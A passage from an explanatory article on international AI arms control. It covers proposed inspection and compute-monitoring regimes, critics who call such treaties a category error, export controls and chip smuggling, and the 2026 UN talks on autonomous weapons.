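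Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as inspectors from individual states. But all ten clauses that protected spy satellites and other national technical means from interference were in two-country treaties, so a broad AI treaty with such a clause would be new. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the clause would help, since governments will probably want to use their own methods to track chips and electricity use.

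One proposal is for a new international inspectorate with three layers. The first would continuously monitor information such as electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing. The second would send inspectors to major sites, both routinely and when something looked unusual. The third would automatically trigger a special inspection when computing activity was unusual, so no government would have to accuse another. Under past treaties, governments have been reluctant to demand such inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally.

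The findings come from a two-day research event in April 2026, and they show what past negotiators chose, not whether those choices worked. Still, they suggest that the United States and China could start with their own inspectors, while a treaty that also covered other countries with large data centres would need an institution. Staffing it could be difficult because international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

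### Is arms control for AI a category error?

Some critics consider all these designs misguided. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They see AI as a general capability, for which countries compete by building up chips, factories, electricity supplies and skilled workers. The same model, they write, can draft a legal document in the morning, write fraudulent emails at noon and help to design proteins in the evening, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on one author's conversation with it.)

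They also argue that a treaty would favour China. American courts would enforce it against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure its own side could ignore it. Since China is behind in leading models and chips, it would gain from slowing everyone else down. As evidence that even hardware is hard to control, they cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with lying about the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services.

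Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access rather than seek a treaty. They believe the Western advantage in these could last five to ten years if governments enforced the controls much more strictly.

Their point about inventory is correct as far as use is concerned. A data centre's stock of chips does not change when a model moves from legal work to fraud, so none of the methods above can verify civilian purpose. But they also say that computing time, weights and talent are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings, which is doubtful for computing time. Governments can count chips, and Harack and colleagues describe a plausible way to check large training runs. Limiting those runs would limit an input, and Dodge and Hochberg also recommend controlling inputs.

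Their preferred policy, export controls, needs some of the same tools. To keep chips from China, the American government has to know where the chips go and who rents them. Smuggling is a problem for both approaches, but it does more damage to a treaty. Export controls can still slow a rival down when some chips are smuggled, because training a leading model takes so many. Under a treaty, each side has to be confident that the other has no large hidden stock.

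The argument about cheating is stronger, but the historical evidence for it is mixed. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but they acknowledge that the other parties knew about them. Those parties failed to respond, and better verification would not have changed that. The example does support the broader claim that a treaty achieves little if its members are unwilling to enforce it. No one can know in advance whether China would cheat on an AI agreement, which is a reason for the United States to demand inspections inside China before accepting any limits. The United States would lose little by asking, even if China refused.

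Fujimoto and Benz take a position between these two. They accept that governments are still working out what they want from AI and so may not be ready for arms control. In the meantime, they favour research on verification and point to confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as sharing information about military AI projects. These measures would not limit anyone, but they could make surprises less likely.

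### Where governments stand

The American government has so far put more effort into competing than into agreeing on limits. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour. That may be partly true, though one could say the same of most governments' proposals. An agreement to declare large training runs was still hypothetical when Daley described one in August 2026.

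Autonomous weapons have come closest to formal negotiations. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement on these weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a text.

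Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, reported for Reuters that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome a significant achievement, but campaigners described it as "watered-down" and warned that the technology would spread before the diplomats had finished.

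Both descriptions are fair. More than a decade of discussion had produced no agreed deadline for a text, and now there is one. But the decision covers weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human control, not large training runs or models that only plan operations or analyse intelligence. Verification has also been a small part of these discussions. Harack and colleagues observed in 2025 that governments generally preferred to apply their own interpretation of the rules to their own weapons, while letting others see very little.

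Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single country could block the result. Supporters could then agree on stricter rules and real inspections. But the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out, and inspectors would then have no right to examine their weapons.
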